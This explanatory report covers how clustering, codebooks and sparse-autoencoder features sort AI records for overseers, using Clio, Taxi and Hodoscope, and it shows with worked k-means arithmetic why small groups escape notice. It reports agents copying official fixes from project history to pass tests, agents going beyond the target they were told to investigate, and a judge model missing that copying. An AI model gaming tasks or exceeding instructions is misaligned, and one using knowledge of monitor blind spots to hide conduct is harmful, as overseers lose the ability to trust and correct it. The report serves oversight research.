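# How machine-generated taxonomies of model behaviour shape what overseers notice

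## What is a machine-generated taxonomy of model behaviour?

A machine-generated taxonomy of model behaviour is a set of categories that software derives from records of what an AI system has done. The records may be conversations with users, measurements of the model's internal activity, or logs of the steps taken by an agent, which is a model that carries out a task by itself with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. The taxonomy is for overseers, who work from categories because they cannot read the records themselves. Overseers are the people and teams, inside or outside the company that built the system, who are responsible for noticing what it does and acting on it.

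By mid-2025 users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At one second per message, a person would need 79 years to read one day's messages. Agents are even harder to review, since one run can last for hours or days and include many steps. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a technical report on a tool for analysing agents, argues that at commercial volumes even having a language model read every run costs too much. The overseer therefore sees a list of named groups with a count beside each. Analysts who use Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a system for studying how people use the company's Claude models, see such groups rather than the underlying conversations.

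### Clusters, codebooks and features

The most common product is a list of clusters. Software converts the text of each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like map coordinates, so that texts with similar content lie close together. A cluster is a group of records whose embeddings are close. A language model then reads some of the records in each cluster and writes a short name or description, the automatic label. In many systems, the designers first pick a facet, which is a question that a model answers about every record, and the software groups the answers instead of the raw text. The choice of facet therefore shapes the clusters and their labels. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on Anthropic's system, used the task that the user wanted done as one facet.

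In an invented example, a bank's chatbot holds 40,000 conversations in a month. The overseer's screen lists "Disputing a card payment" (6,200 conversations), "Resetting a forgotten password" (5,900) and, far down, "Asking how to hide income from the tax office" (85). The overseer opens only the last of these three.

A codebook is a list of categories with definitions and rules for assigning material to them. Social scientists have long written codebooks so that several people can sort the same interviews in the same way, and language models now write them too. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight models write codebooks for interviews from one organisation. Each category needed a label, a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example. The researchers added one fixed code for relevant content that fitted nowhere else. Each model drew up its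 categories from 15 interviews on each of six themes and then applied them to all 668 interviews, so a subject absent from the samples could not get its own category.

An entry for an AI system, also invented here, might be labelled "Unrequested change" and defined as the agent altering a file that the user did not ask it to alter. It would cover deletions and renamings, but not temporary files that the agent creates and then removes. The entry might give the example of a user who asks for one spelling correction and an agent that rewrites the menu on every page. A reader can dispute the boundary of this category because it is a written rule, whereas the boundary of a cluster depends on distances between lists of numbers, so the reader can only look at the members and guess what they share.

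Researchers have applied the same method to an AI system's behaviour. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study of a therapy chatbot, summarised the therapeutic techniques in 606 conversations and produced a taxonomy of 12 categories, including "Behavioral activation and action planning".

The remaining product is a set of features, which describe what happens inside the model rather than what it writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. Single positions in that list are hard to interpret because each may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, which it learns from examples. Each entry is a feature, and it is inactive on most inputs. The usual way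 to name a feature, described in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), is to collect the texts on which it is active and ask a language model what they have in common.

One map of a Google model has 16,384 features. Templeton et al. (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, too many to label by hand. A hypothetical feature might be active on "as you rightly say", "I completely agree" and "good point", and be labelled "agreeing with the user". An overseer could then check whether it is active more often in a new version of the model.

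Overseers do use features in this way, at least experimentally. The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools the company tried when it assessed the model's alignment. Features also work on plain text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used labelled features to compare models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models did.

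*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, explains that training typically rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation accurately and for using few dictionary entries. These rewards don't ensure that an entry matches a concept a person would recognise, so someone has to test that separately.

### Induced and prewritten taxonomies

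All of these are induced taxonomies, in which the categories are derived from the data. It is older and still more common for people to write the categories first. Prewritten taxonomies include a company's usage policy, which categorises forbidden conduct, and the rubric an AI judge uses to decide which faults to mark. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT, sorts messages into asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants the model to produce something) and expressing (the user wants neither).

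Prewritten categories stay the same from month to month, which makes trends easy to read, and someone can be asked to defend them. However, they cover only what their writers thought of. Induced categories can reveal behaviours those writers missed, but nobody has decided where one category ends and another begins.

In practice the two kinds mix. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), the user sets a range for the number of groups and can also choose a "lens", such as sorting by type of issue. The researchers in the therapy study merged two of the machine-generated categories by hand. An induced taxonomy also becomes a prewritten one when it is used to sort new data. For example, Dar's system assigns new steps to the existing categories until someone publishes a new version.

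Monitoring can be supervised or unsupervised. A supervised monitor is a rule or an AI judge that checks for behaviour specified in advance. Unsupervised monitoring brings unusual patterns to a person's attention without specifying the behaviour beforehand, and the person decides whether anything is wrong. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) borrows these terms from machine learning and illustrates the difference with a test of programming skill. Some agents had looked through a project's record of past changes, found the official solution and copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. This example covers one action and one model, since superseded, so it gives no rate of failure, but it does show how a judge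 can see the evidence of a problem and miss it for lack of the right category.

### Why every taxonomy leaves something out

The general argument is older than language models. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how institutions classify diseases, viruses, nursing work and, under apartheid, people by race. They concluded that "each category valorizes some point of view and silences another". Ranking pupils by standardised tests, for instance, makes some skills visible and others invisible. They thought that no design could avoid this and that it was not bad in itself, but that it was a choice with consequences that somebody should answer for.

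Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. An ideal system would sort by a consistent principle, put each thing in exactly one box, and have a box for everything. None of the working systems they examined met these conditions, and they doubt that any could.

Their evidence consists of case histories of systems that people built and maintained, so applying it to software is an inference. Clustering is only an apparent counterexample. A program that assigns each record to the nearest cluster puts every record in exactly one cluster, but it ignores how far away that cluster is. Even a record that resembles nothing else is assigned to one. The broader thesis also holds on logical grounds, because grouping things by one property means disregarding others. The thesis doesn't establish which disregarded properties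 matter to an overseer, since that depends on the system and on what could go wrong with it.

### Four ways a taxonomy can mislead

The simplest failure is putting a case in the wrong category. Anthropic found such errors in its own prewritten safety classifiers, which sometimes flagged job seekers' questions about their own résumés, because these contained personal information, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons games. The same classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when the user had asked for a translation. Reviewers can at least count these errors by rereading a sample of cases and comparing their judgments with the classifier's.

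A label can also misdescribe a group whose members do belong together. The model that writes the label usually sees only a few of them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) warns that automatic explanations of features may be too broad or may follow a surface cue, so it treats the names as hypotheses. The invented feature "agreeing with the user" might actually respond to any polite phrase, including those in a letter of complaint. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature, and better supported once it predicts which unseen texts will activate it.

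Other cases go into a residual category, such as "other" or "none of the above". The researchers in the therapy study left this category out of their analysis because they could not test it. That decision was statistically defensible, but it meant that the results omitted any technique the chatbot used outside the named categories. Overseers can still track the size of a residual category, and growth gives them a reason to examine the cases in it.

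A missing class, where the taxonomy has no category for a kind of case, gives no such signal. The cases are scattered among other categories or left out, and each assignment may look reasonable when checked alone. Checking for consistency doesn't help either. Tamme and colleagues point out that a model can apply a category system reliably while the system suppresses a distinction that another model would have kept. A class can also go missing over time. Dar notes that agents' behaviour may drift, so that an old taxonomy imposes "a stale lens on new data".

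### Ten actions, sorted twice

Suppose an agent fixes bugs in three software projects and leaves a log of ten actions. The example is invented, but the copying in it follows a real case that Zhong and colleagues describe.

| | Action | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the function that computes tax | Web shop | Find code |
| 2 | Copies a finished fix from the record of past changes | Web shop | Copy a fix |
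| 3 | Edits the tax function | Web shop | Edit code |
| 4 | Runs the tests | Web shop | Test |
| 5 | Searches for the function that reads dates | Calendar | Find code |
| 6 | Copies a finished fix from the record of past changes | Calendar | Copy a fix |
| 7 | Edits the date function | Calendar | Edit code |
| 8 | Runs the tests | Calendar | Test |
| 9 | Searches for the function that lists legal moves | Chess program | Find code |
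| 10 | Copies a finished fix from the record of past changes | Chess program | Copy a fix |

Sorting the log by project gives three groups, "Correcting tax in a web shop" (4), "Repairing dates in a calendar" (4) and "Fixing moves in a chess program" (2). An overseer would see ordinary maintenance and have little reason to open any of them. Sorting it by purpose gives "Finding code" (3), "Editing code" (2), "Running tests" (2) and "Copying a finished fix from the project's history" (3). An overseer would then see that nearly a third of the agent's work looks like taking the answer instead of working it out.

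In both lists, every action is in the right group and every label is true of its members. The list by project has no class for copying, so the copying actions are spread across the groups, one in each. The lists themselves create different impressions, but experiments are needed to measure how much such differences sway real reviewers.

Sorting by project is also a realistic problem. Zhong and colleagues warn that software can group the raw text of agents' actions by codebase, because each project has its own vocabulary. They therefore have a model restate each action in general terms before the software compares them.

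Even with purpose as the facet, the number of groups can affect whether the overseer notices the copied fixes. If the overseer asks for three groups instead of four, the software has to merge two of them. Searching for code and copying from the history both involve reading through the project, so the software would probably combine them into "Inspecting project files and history" (6), beside "Editing code" (2) and "Running tests" (2). The label would be accurate, but the three copied fixes would be inside the largest and most ordinary-looking group.

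## How does clustering turn conversations into categories, and what gets lost?

Clio is a good case study because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts, the names of the models it ran on and most of its settings. Anthropic still relies on the method. For a June report on the economy, Anthropic (2026) clustered requests to see which coding tasks people take up at weekends. In August the company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and described a pilot in which three outside research groups used it.

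Language models first answer a set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. The answers are converted into embeddings, which an algorithm called k-means groups into clusters. Language models then title the clusters and arrange the titles in a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a list or map. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

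Clustering can hide cases at nearly every stage. Suppose a sample contains 500 conversations in which someone wants help writing a reference for a former employee, and 30 in which someone wants a reference from a made-up employer. An overseer looking for fraud would want to find the 30.

### The question about each conversation

Clio works on a random sample, which leaves out most conversations. The published results also exclude Anthropic's business customers. No taxonomy can include activity that never reaches the monitor, a limit that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes for monitoring in general. Analysts can narrow the sample further by having a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answer a yes-or-no screening question about each conversation and removing those that get a "no".

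The same small model then answers the facet question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out proper nouns and personal details. Clustering can't separate conversations by anything the answer omits. "The user asked for a job reference" would be correct for all 530 conversations in the example but would make the 30 indistinguishable from the rest. Because the question is about the user's request, the answer also wouldn't mention if Claude made up a qualification in some of the letters.

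Reviewers at Anthropic compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the model had left out some requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which helps an overseer as long as the model can recognise the harm. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, and the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster.

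In its account of the pilot, Anthropic (2026) warns that a poorly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The company's own staff try to avoid this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, could not do that because each new dataset needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford group's results because staff strongly suspected that the prompt was misphrased.

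A question can also produce categories that the conversations barely support. If the facet asks what Claude did wrong, the model will find a fault in every conversation, including the many in which Claude behaved well. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical facet about users' attitudes to running, where the model might infer that someone asking for book recommendations dislikes running because readers prefer to sit still. The company advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", and strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from facets without that option. Forced answers can also hide real problems, because a serious fault may end up in a cluster with dozens of trivial ones.

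### How k-means divides the answers

Clio's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, places each answer in a space of 768 dimensions. The analyst decides how many clusters there will be, a number called k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the total squared distance between the points and their centres as small as possible:

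J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the centre of cluster j. The inner sum runs over the points x in that cluster, and the outer sum runs over all k clusters. The formula gives every conversation equal weight, regardless of its importance, so the best place for an extra centre is wherever it lowers the total most.

Take a group of n points that share one centre. Suppose that m of them get a centre of their own, and that d is the distance between the mean of those m and the mean of the other n − m. The total then falls by

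m(n − m)/n · d²

The shared centre lies on the line between the two means, at a distance of (n − m)/n · d from the mean of the m points and m/n · d from the mean of the others. Giving each set a centre at its own mean reduces that set's sum of squared distances by its number of points times the square of the distance its centre moved. The two reductions add up to the expression above.

Suppose k-means can place one more centre. It could separate the 30 invented references from the 500 genuine ones, which are 0.5 away from them. Or it could split 2,000 requests for help with a cover letter into two halves, say for office jobs and shop jobs, which are only 0.15 apart.

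| Use of the spare centre | m | n | d | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the invented references | 30 | 530 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Split the cover letters in half | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 11.25 |

The spare centre goes to the cover letters. The invented references are more than three times as far from their neighbours as the two kinds of cover letter are from each other, but there are only 30 of them. At the same distance, it would take 50 for them to get the centre, or 110 if the number of cover letters doubled. A bigger sample doesn't help by itself, because ten times as many conversations of every kind would make both gains ten times larger. A larger k would help, but the 30 would get their own centre only after every split of an ordinary topic that gains more than 7.1.

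These figures are invented and show the best arrangement under the formula. In practice, k-means usually starts from random positions and can end with a worse arrangement, so the 30 might get a centre by chance. Anthropic cautions that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that a difference in size between two clusters may reflect randomness in the model's wording rather than how common the behaviours are. Using a different model would change the categories further.

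Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though kinds of conversation shade into one another without clear gaps. They adjusted the number of clusters, k, to the size of the sample, sometimes using many thousands. They did not publish the values of k because people could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster. This reason is sensible, but in giving it they also acknowledge that a group can be too small for Clio to separate, and without the values outside readers can't calculate how small.

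### Titles, minimum sizes and the hierarchy

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries drawn at random from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The researchers instructed it to make the title reflect most of the summaries rather than just one or two. If the 30 invented references share a cluster with the 500 genuine ones, a random 50 will include about three invented ones, and the model will reasonably call the cluster something like "Write employment reference letters".

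Anthropic's reviewers checked 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of the clusters of conversations flagged by safety tools. The inaccurate titles in the flagged group were usually too generic about the type of harm. These are good results, but reviewers doing the same check would miss the loss in the example, because a reference from an invented employer is still an employment reference and they would mark both the assignment and the title as correct.

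Titles can also overstate harm. The prompts encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour specifically, and those for the higher levels of the hierarchy slightly favour clusters that do so. Anthropic warns that agreement with a user may therefore be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without caveats "overconfidence". Titles tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical conversation is milder than the title suggests. This bias would not keep the invented references from being lost, because the model can emphasise a harm only if it detects one, and three odd requests for a letter are easy to miss.

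In runs for research, Clio then removes any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This protects privacy, since a very small cluster might describe an identifiable person. It could also remove the invented references even if they had a cluster centre of their own, especially if a handful of people had written all 30 requests. A language model then reads the remaining clusters' titles and descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information.

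Anthropic now merges some of the clusters that fall below the minimum. Their conversations are still counted, but unrelated activities may share a title. The company also plans to raise the minimums substantially. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London, whom it had asked to try to identify users from the pilot's results, identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Larger clusters would make such links less likely, but rare activities will be harder to see. Outside researchers lose a little more at the final review, where staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each of the three studies. The removals included descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

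Thousands of titles are still too many to read, so Clio sorts them into broader categories. It first groups similar titles into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then proposes higher-level categories for each neighbourhood, merges near-duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and renames each category to suit its members. Clio repeats these steps until the top level is short enough. In one costing example, 1,000 clusters become 100 categories and then ten.

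The model must choose a category for every cluster, and the prompt has no "none of these" option. Some of the resulting groupings are odd. In a test on artificial conversations, many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues concede that this title is technically correct but does not describe a single kind of thing. Someone checking the top level for political content could easily overlook this category.

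The map is the only stage that does not change any assignments. It reduces the 768 dimensions to two so that clusters can appear as dots, which the analyst can colour by size, growth or the rate at which safety classifiers flag them. The colouring affects where people look first. A small cluster of invented references would not stand out on a map coloured by size, or on one coloured by flag rate if the classifiers had missed it.

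### What the validation tested

The best-known figure for Clio's accuracy is 94%, the share of test conversations it put under the right one of 20 broad topics. Guessing would have achieved 5%. The researchers wrote the list of topics, which included financial planning. A Claude model divided these into narrower subjects and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the topics. The researchers then gave it the list and had it place each cluster under one of the 20.

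Accuracy was at least 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or processing such material, and partly to overlap between subjects such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

This is a fair test of whether Clio can sort conversations into known topics, but it can't show whether Clio would reveal a category nobody had anticipated, because every conversation came from a topic on the researchers' list. At the last step, the researchers even gave Clio the correct top-level categories, so it couldn't leave one out. They also ran Clio without the list, but they judged those results by eye, asking whether the categories sensibly divided the topics they already knew.

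Errors on small groups also barely affect the score. The 20 topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each. If the set had included 30 conversations with invented references and Clio had misplaced all of them, its accuracy would have dropped by 0.15 of a percentage point. A more relevant test would mix in a few dozen conversations of a kind not on the topic list and record how often Clio gave them their own recognisable cluster. The published validation includes no such test.

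Anthropic notes that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to facets about a conversation's topic. Nobody validated facets that ask Claude to judge how the model behaved or how the user felt, and the company says researchers should not cite the figures in support of clusters based on those facets.

### What Clio found in use

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they remove the minimum cluster sizes and the check for private information, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to individual accounts. In these runs the invented references could not be filtered out for being too few, but to be noticed they would still need a distinctive summary, a cluster centre and an informative title.

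The clearest successes involve coordinated accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company removed. Another large cluster came from accounts that used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Clio grouped requests by meaning, so it caught some attempts that varied too much in format to be found by searching for matching text.

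Clustering exposed the spam network, whereas a reviewer reading these conversations one at a time could have approved every message in it. But all three cases involved high volumes, which k-means is better at detecting, so they provide no evidence about small groups. Anthropic also has no way to count the networks that Clio missed.

Two other uses were meant to reveal risks that nobody had predicted. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for conversations even loosely connected to American politics and clustered them. Most of the activity was harmless, such as explaining how the political system works. Some clusters led to further runs, manual review and the removal of accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its policy already prohibited this, so the published results mostly show risks it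 already knew about.

The other run followed the October 2024 release of a Claude model that could operate a computer. Staff used the clusters to refine their safety measures and to act against accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues do not name any unexpected harm that the clusters revealed. Anthropic later added a separate method for monitoring computer use. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes this method as early research.

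Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A Claude model scored 500,000 conversations for concern, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two measures rose and fell together perfectly.

The disagreements were more useful than the overall figure. Where concern was high but flags were few, the classifiers were probably missing something. This is how the researchers noticed that the classifiers were missing translations of sexually explicit content. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster about an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

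For this comparison, the researchers treated the concern score as the correct answer. They had some grounds for this, since the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with human reviewers' ratings of 200 conversations. But the method can find a classifier's mistakes only where its results differ from the model's. If both rate a harmful practice as harmless, the cluster's low score and few flags count as agreement. The method might well miss the invented references for this reason, because a polite request for a letter contains little that would raise the score or trigger a flag.

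Averaging can also hide a few high-scoring conversations in a large cluster. If five conversations in a cluster of 100 get the maximum score of 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.2. To keep their published chart readable, Tamkin and colleagues omitted clusters with an average below 1.75, so this cluster would appear only if at least 19 of its conversations scored 5.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is a poor tool for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences could be serious, as with one isolated case of extreme misuse. They add that it "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors", because flaws in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could let harmful conduct through. An overseer who finds no cluster about fraud can therefore conclude only that fraud is probably not a large and distinctive part of the sample. Smaller amounts remain possible,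 and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much smaller without knowing k.

In keeping with these limits, Anthropic treats clusters as leads for investigation and does not penalise accounts based on a cluster alone. To measure how common a behaviour is, the company now recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using clusters only to see what each category contains. This makes the counts more reliable, but fixed categories, like any prewritten taxonomy, can miss behaviours that nobody anticipated.

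### Sorting an agent's steps

Dar's Taxi, described in November 2026, applies many of the same methods to agents. It sorts individual steps, such as a message or a tool call, whereas Clio sorts whole conversations. A run may contain dozens of ordinary steps and one that exceeds the agent's instructions. A two-sentence summary of the run could easily omit that step, but Taxi assigns each step to a cluster separately. Taxi also embeds the text of the step directly, so its clusters don't depend on a model's answer to a facet question, but irrelevant material, such as a long block of code, can affect which cluster a step is assigned to.

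Taxi's simplest taxonomy comes from k-means, so the spare-centre arithmetic applies to it too. K-means assigns each step that has an embedding to the nearest centre. A language model then labels each cluster from a few steps near its centre, without seeing the other clusters. The labels therefore describe each cluster's most typical steps, and unusual steps at the edge don't affect them.

A more elaborate version gives the job to an agent, which treats the k-means clusters as proposals that it can split or merge. The agent also reads the steps farthest from each centre, because those can show that a cluster mixes several behaviours. Some of its categories can be text patterns or written definitions, and steps that fit no category can remain unassigned.

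Taxi's users can also open the steps in a cluster or search the full text of the records, whereas Clio's research users see only titles, descriptions and counts. An overseer who already suspected that people were inventing employers could search Taxi for examples, however the records were clustered, but one without that suspicion would still depend on the clusters.

Dar briefly describes five problems that clusters exposed in real use. In one, agents had gone beyond the target the user had told them to investigate, although each run looked successful judged by its outcome. In another, a faulty tool kept reporting "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded, and the agents worked around it and often finished their tasks anyway. These are anecdotes, and Dar gives no count of what the clusters missed. Like the coordinated accounts in Clio, all five problems involve a pattern that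 recurred many times.

Taxi also gives a real example of an agent log sorted twice. Dar built two taxonomies of the 87,140 steps in 10,515 runs where four agents had judged whether security warnings about code were genuine. One grouped the steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. The other grouped them first by tool and then by what the code was about. With the second, Dar found that all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on two subjects, one of them a group of security flaws in website code that runs in the browser, but almost 90% of the time on code from third parties or code not in live use. The taxonomy of activities had no categories for most of these subjects, so an overseer who had only that one could have studied every group without learning where the agents were failing.

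## Would another model have drawn up the same categories?

Language models write many of the summaries, labels and codebooks that overseers work from, so the categories may depend partly on which model a developer used. Tamme and colleagues tested this by giving eight models the same interviews and the same instructions. The models drew up noticeably different codebooks, and they also applied a shared codebook differently.

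### One set of interviews, 48 codebooks

An AI interviewer conducted the 668 interviews inside one organisation, on six themes that included employee engagement and training in AI. The researchers split the answers into 13,166 passages, nearly all of 80 words or fewer, before giving them to any model. Every model therefore sorted the same passages, so none of the disagreement came from dividing the answers differently.

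The panel had four Anthropic models and one each from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. For each theme, each model read the same 15 interviews and wrote its own codebook of at most 30 categories. Their instructions were to use as few categories as would cover the material.

Each model then sorted all the passages three times with its own codebooks and three times with a shared set that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had written. It could give a passage several categories or none. Opus had only one set to apply, because its own codebooks were the shared ones. That makes 15 combinations of model and codebook for each theme, and 270 runs in all.

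The codebooks divided the material differently. For interviews about how teams were getting on, Opus had five workload categories: working hours, stress or energy, causes of a heavy load, time protected for recovery, and whether the load was sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 had three: the intensity and sustainability of the workload, how teams prioritised and allocated tasks, and fragmented work with frequent task switching.

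Suppose a manager wants to know whether people work too many hours. With Opus's codebook, an analyst could count remarks about hours separately from complaints about stress. With GPT-4.1's, both would probably fall under intensity and sustainability, and the analyst would have to reread the passages to tell them apart. GPT-4.1's codebook, however, has a category for switching between tasks. In Opus's, those remarks would probably fall under workload drivers, together with every other cause. An analyst couldn't count them by merging Opus's categories, so Opus's longer list isn't just a more detailed version of GPT-4.1's.

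The models also had to mark which categories formed a scale, such as low to high satisfaction. On employee engagement, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 marked 15 of its 16 categories as scales, while DeepSeek's model marked none of its 27. An analyst using Haiku's codebook could report that satisfaction had risen, but one using DeepSeek's could report only how often people mentioned it.

### How far the models agreed

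Tamme and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard score that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between runs about the same passage. Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers picked at random from the whole theme, regardless of passage. Alpha is 1 if the runs always match and 0 if they match no better than chance.

Since a passage can have several categories, two runs can partly disagree. Identical lists of categories are at distance 0, and lists with nothing in common are at distance 1. If one run assigns "working hours" and another assigns "working hours" and "stress", the lists share one category out of two, a similarity of 1/2. The formula multiplies this by 2/3 because one list contains the other, which gives a similarity of 1/3 and a distance of 2/3. Because partial matches still count as mostly different, many of the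 disagreements behind a middling alpha can be partial matches.

The table gives each model's results with its own codebooks, averaged over the six themes.

| Model | Categories in a codebook | Passages given a category | Agreement with itself (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 22.2 | 74% | .86 |
| Sonnet 5 | 22.0 | 75% | .86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 17.5 | 67% | .80 |
| Fable 5 | 24.8 | 70% | .92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 61% | .84 |
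| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 66% | .80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 68% | .83 |
| DeepSeek v4-pro | 25.0 | 66% | .76 |

Agreement between different models on the shared codebooks averaged about .69. This means that they disagreed 31% as much as random answers would, not that they agreed on 69% of the passages. One model's repeated runs on the same codebooks disagreed between 9% and 22% as much as random answers would. The wording of the categories was identical throughout, so the extra disagreement between models is about how to read them.

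Writing a codebook gave a model no clear advantage in applying it. Five of the seven models other than Opus applied Opus's codebooks slightly more consistently than their own. The four Anthropic models agreed with one another a little more than the other four did (.71 against .68), but an Anthropic model had written the codebooks they used.

Models with longer codebooks did not categorise more of the passages. Every model left between a quarter and two fifths of them uncategorised, even though each codebook had a residual category. Some of these passages may have been irrelevant. In other cases the model skipped a passage in its output, which the study counted as leaving it uncategorised. Such gaps can raise alpha, because two runs that both leave a passage uncategorised count as agreeing perfectly.

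Some of the differences between models may come from their settings. In a side test on 60 passages, the researchers reduced how much Gemini reasoned before answering, and its agreement with itself rose from .76 to .82. A bigger limitation for overseers is that the study used workplace interviews. Nobody knows whether models would disagree more or less about an agent's log, which is more repetitive but also more technical.

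### Shuffled data and repeated runs

Each model wrote each codebook only once, so the study can't show how much two attempts by the same model might also have differed. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, give reason to expect some difference. They had GPT-4.1 label 250 conversations from each of several datasets, using either a label it had already used or a new one for each conversation. Changing the order of the conversations produced different groups.

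The order in which the model reads the actions can affect the categories in this procedure, because it can reuse early labels for later actions. In the invented agent log, if the model first reads about a search through the project's files, it may create the label "Inspecting the project". That label will fit well enough when the model then reads that the agent copied a finished fix from the project's history. If it reads about the copying first, it may create "Copying a finished fix", and the overseer will see a group with that name.

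K-means avoids this problem because it works on all the embeddings together. Given the same embeddings and the same starting centres, it returns the same clusters regardless of the order of the records. However, it doesn't name the clusters or determine how many there should be.

Soroka and colleagues combined the two methods. As in Clio, a language model summarises the conversations, k-means groups the summaries and the model describes each cluster. Here, though, k-means makes more clusters than the data should need. The program then picks the two clusters with the most similar descriptions and asks the model whether to merge them. It repeats this until the model accepts no more mergers.

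Repeated runs gave very similar groups on most of the datasets. The exceptions were conversations about insurance and about programming, which the researchers think can each be divided sensibly in more than one way. One could sort the insurance conversations by task or by the type of business seeking cover, and the programming ones by the kind of question or by programming language. When repeated runs disagree, the material may support two taxonomies, each missing a distinction that the other captures.

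If a method gives the same groups whenever it runs on the same data, a new group in the next month's results probably reflects a change in the conversations. A new cluster in Clio is weaker evidence of such a change, because Clio's k-means step works on sentences that Claude writes afresh for each run. Anthropic warns that variations in Claude's wording can split one topic across several clusters, and that there is often no single best way to divide the data.

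But a method can produce the same categories every time and still be uninformative. On a dataset of shopping sessions, GPT-4.1 put everything under "Online Shopping and Purchase", a label that would stay the same after any amount of shuffling. Stability can even prolong a failure. If k-means always produced the same clusters, it would leave the 30 invented job references among the genuine ones every month, whereas a different random start might occasionally separate them, just as it changes some of the entries in a dictionary of internal features.

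### Reliability and validity

Alpha measures only reliability, the consistency of a measurement, and not validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. If all eight models put the invented references under "employment references" every time, their agreement on those letters would be perfect, but an overseer looking for fraud would learn nothing from it. Tamme and colleagues point out that agreement between repeated runs of one model is particularly weak evidence of validity, because the runs share the same training and can repeat the same mistake.

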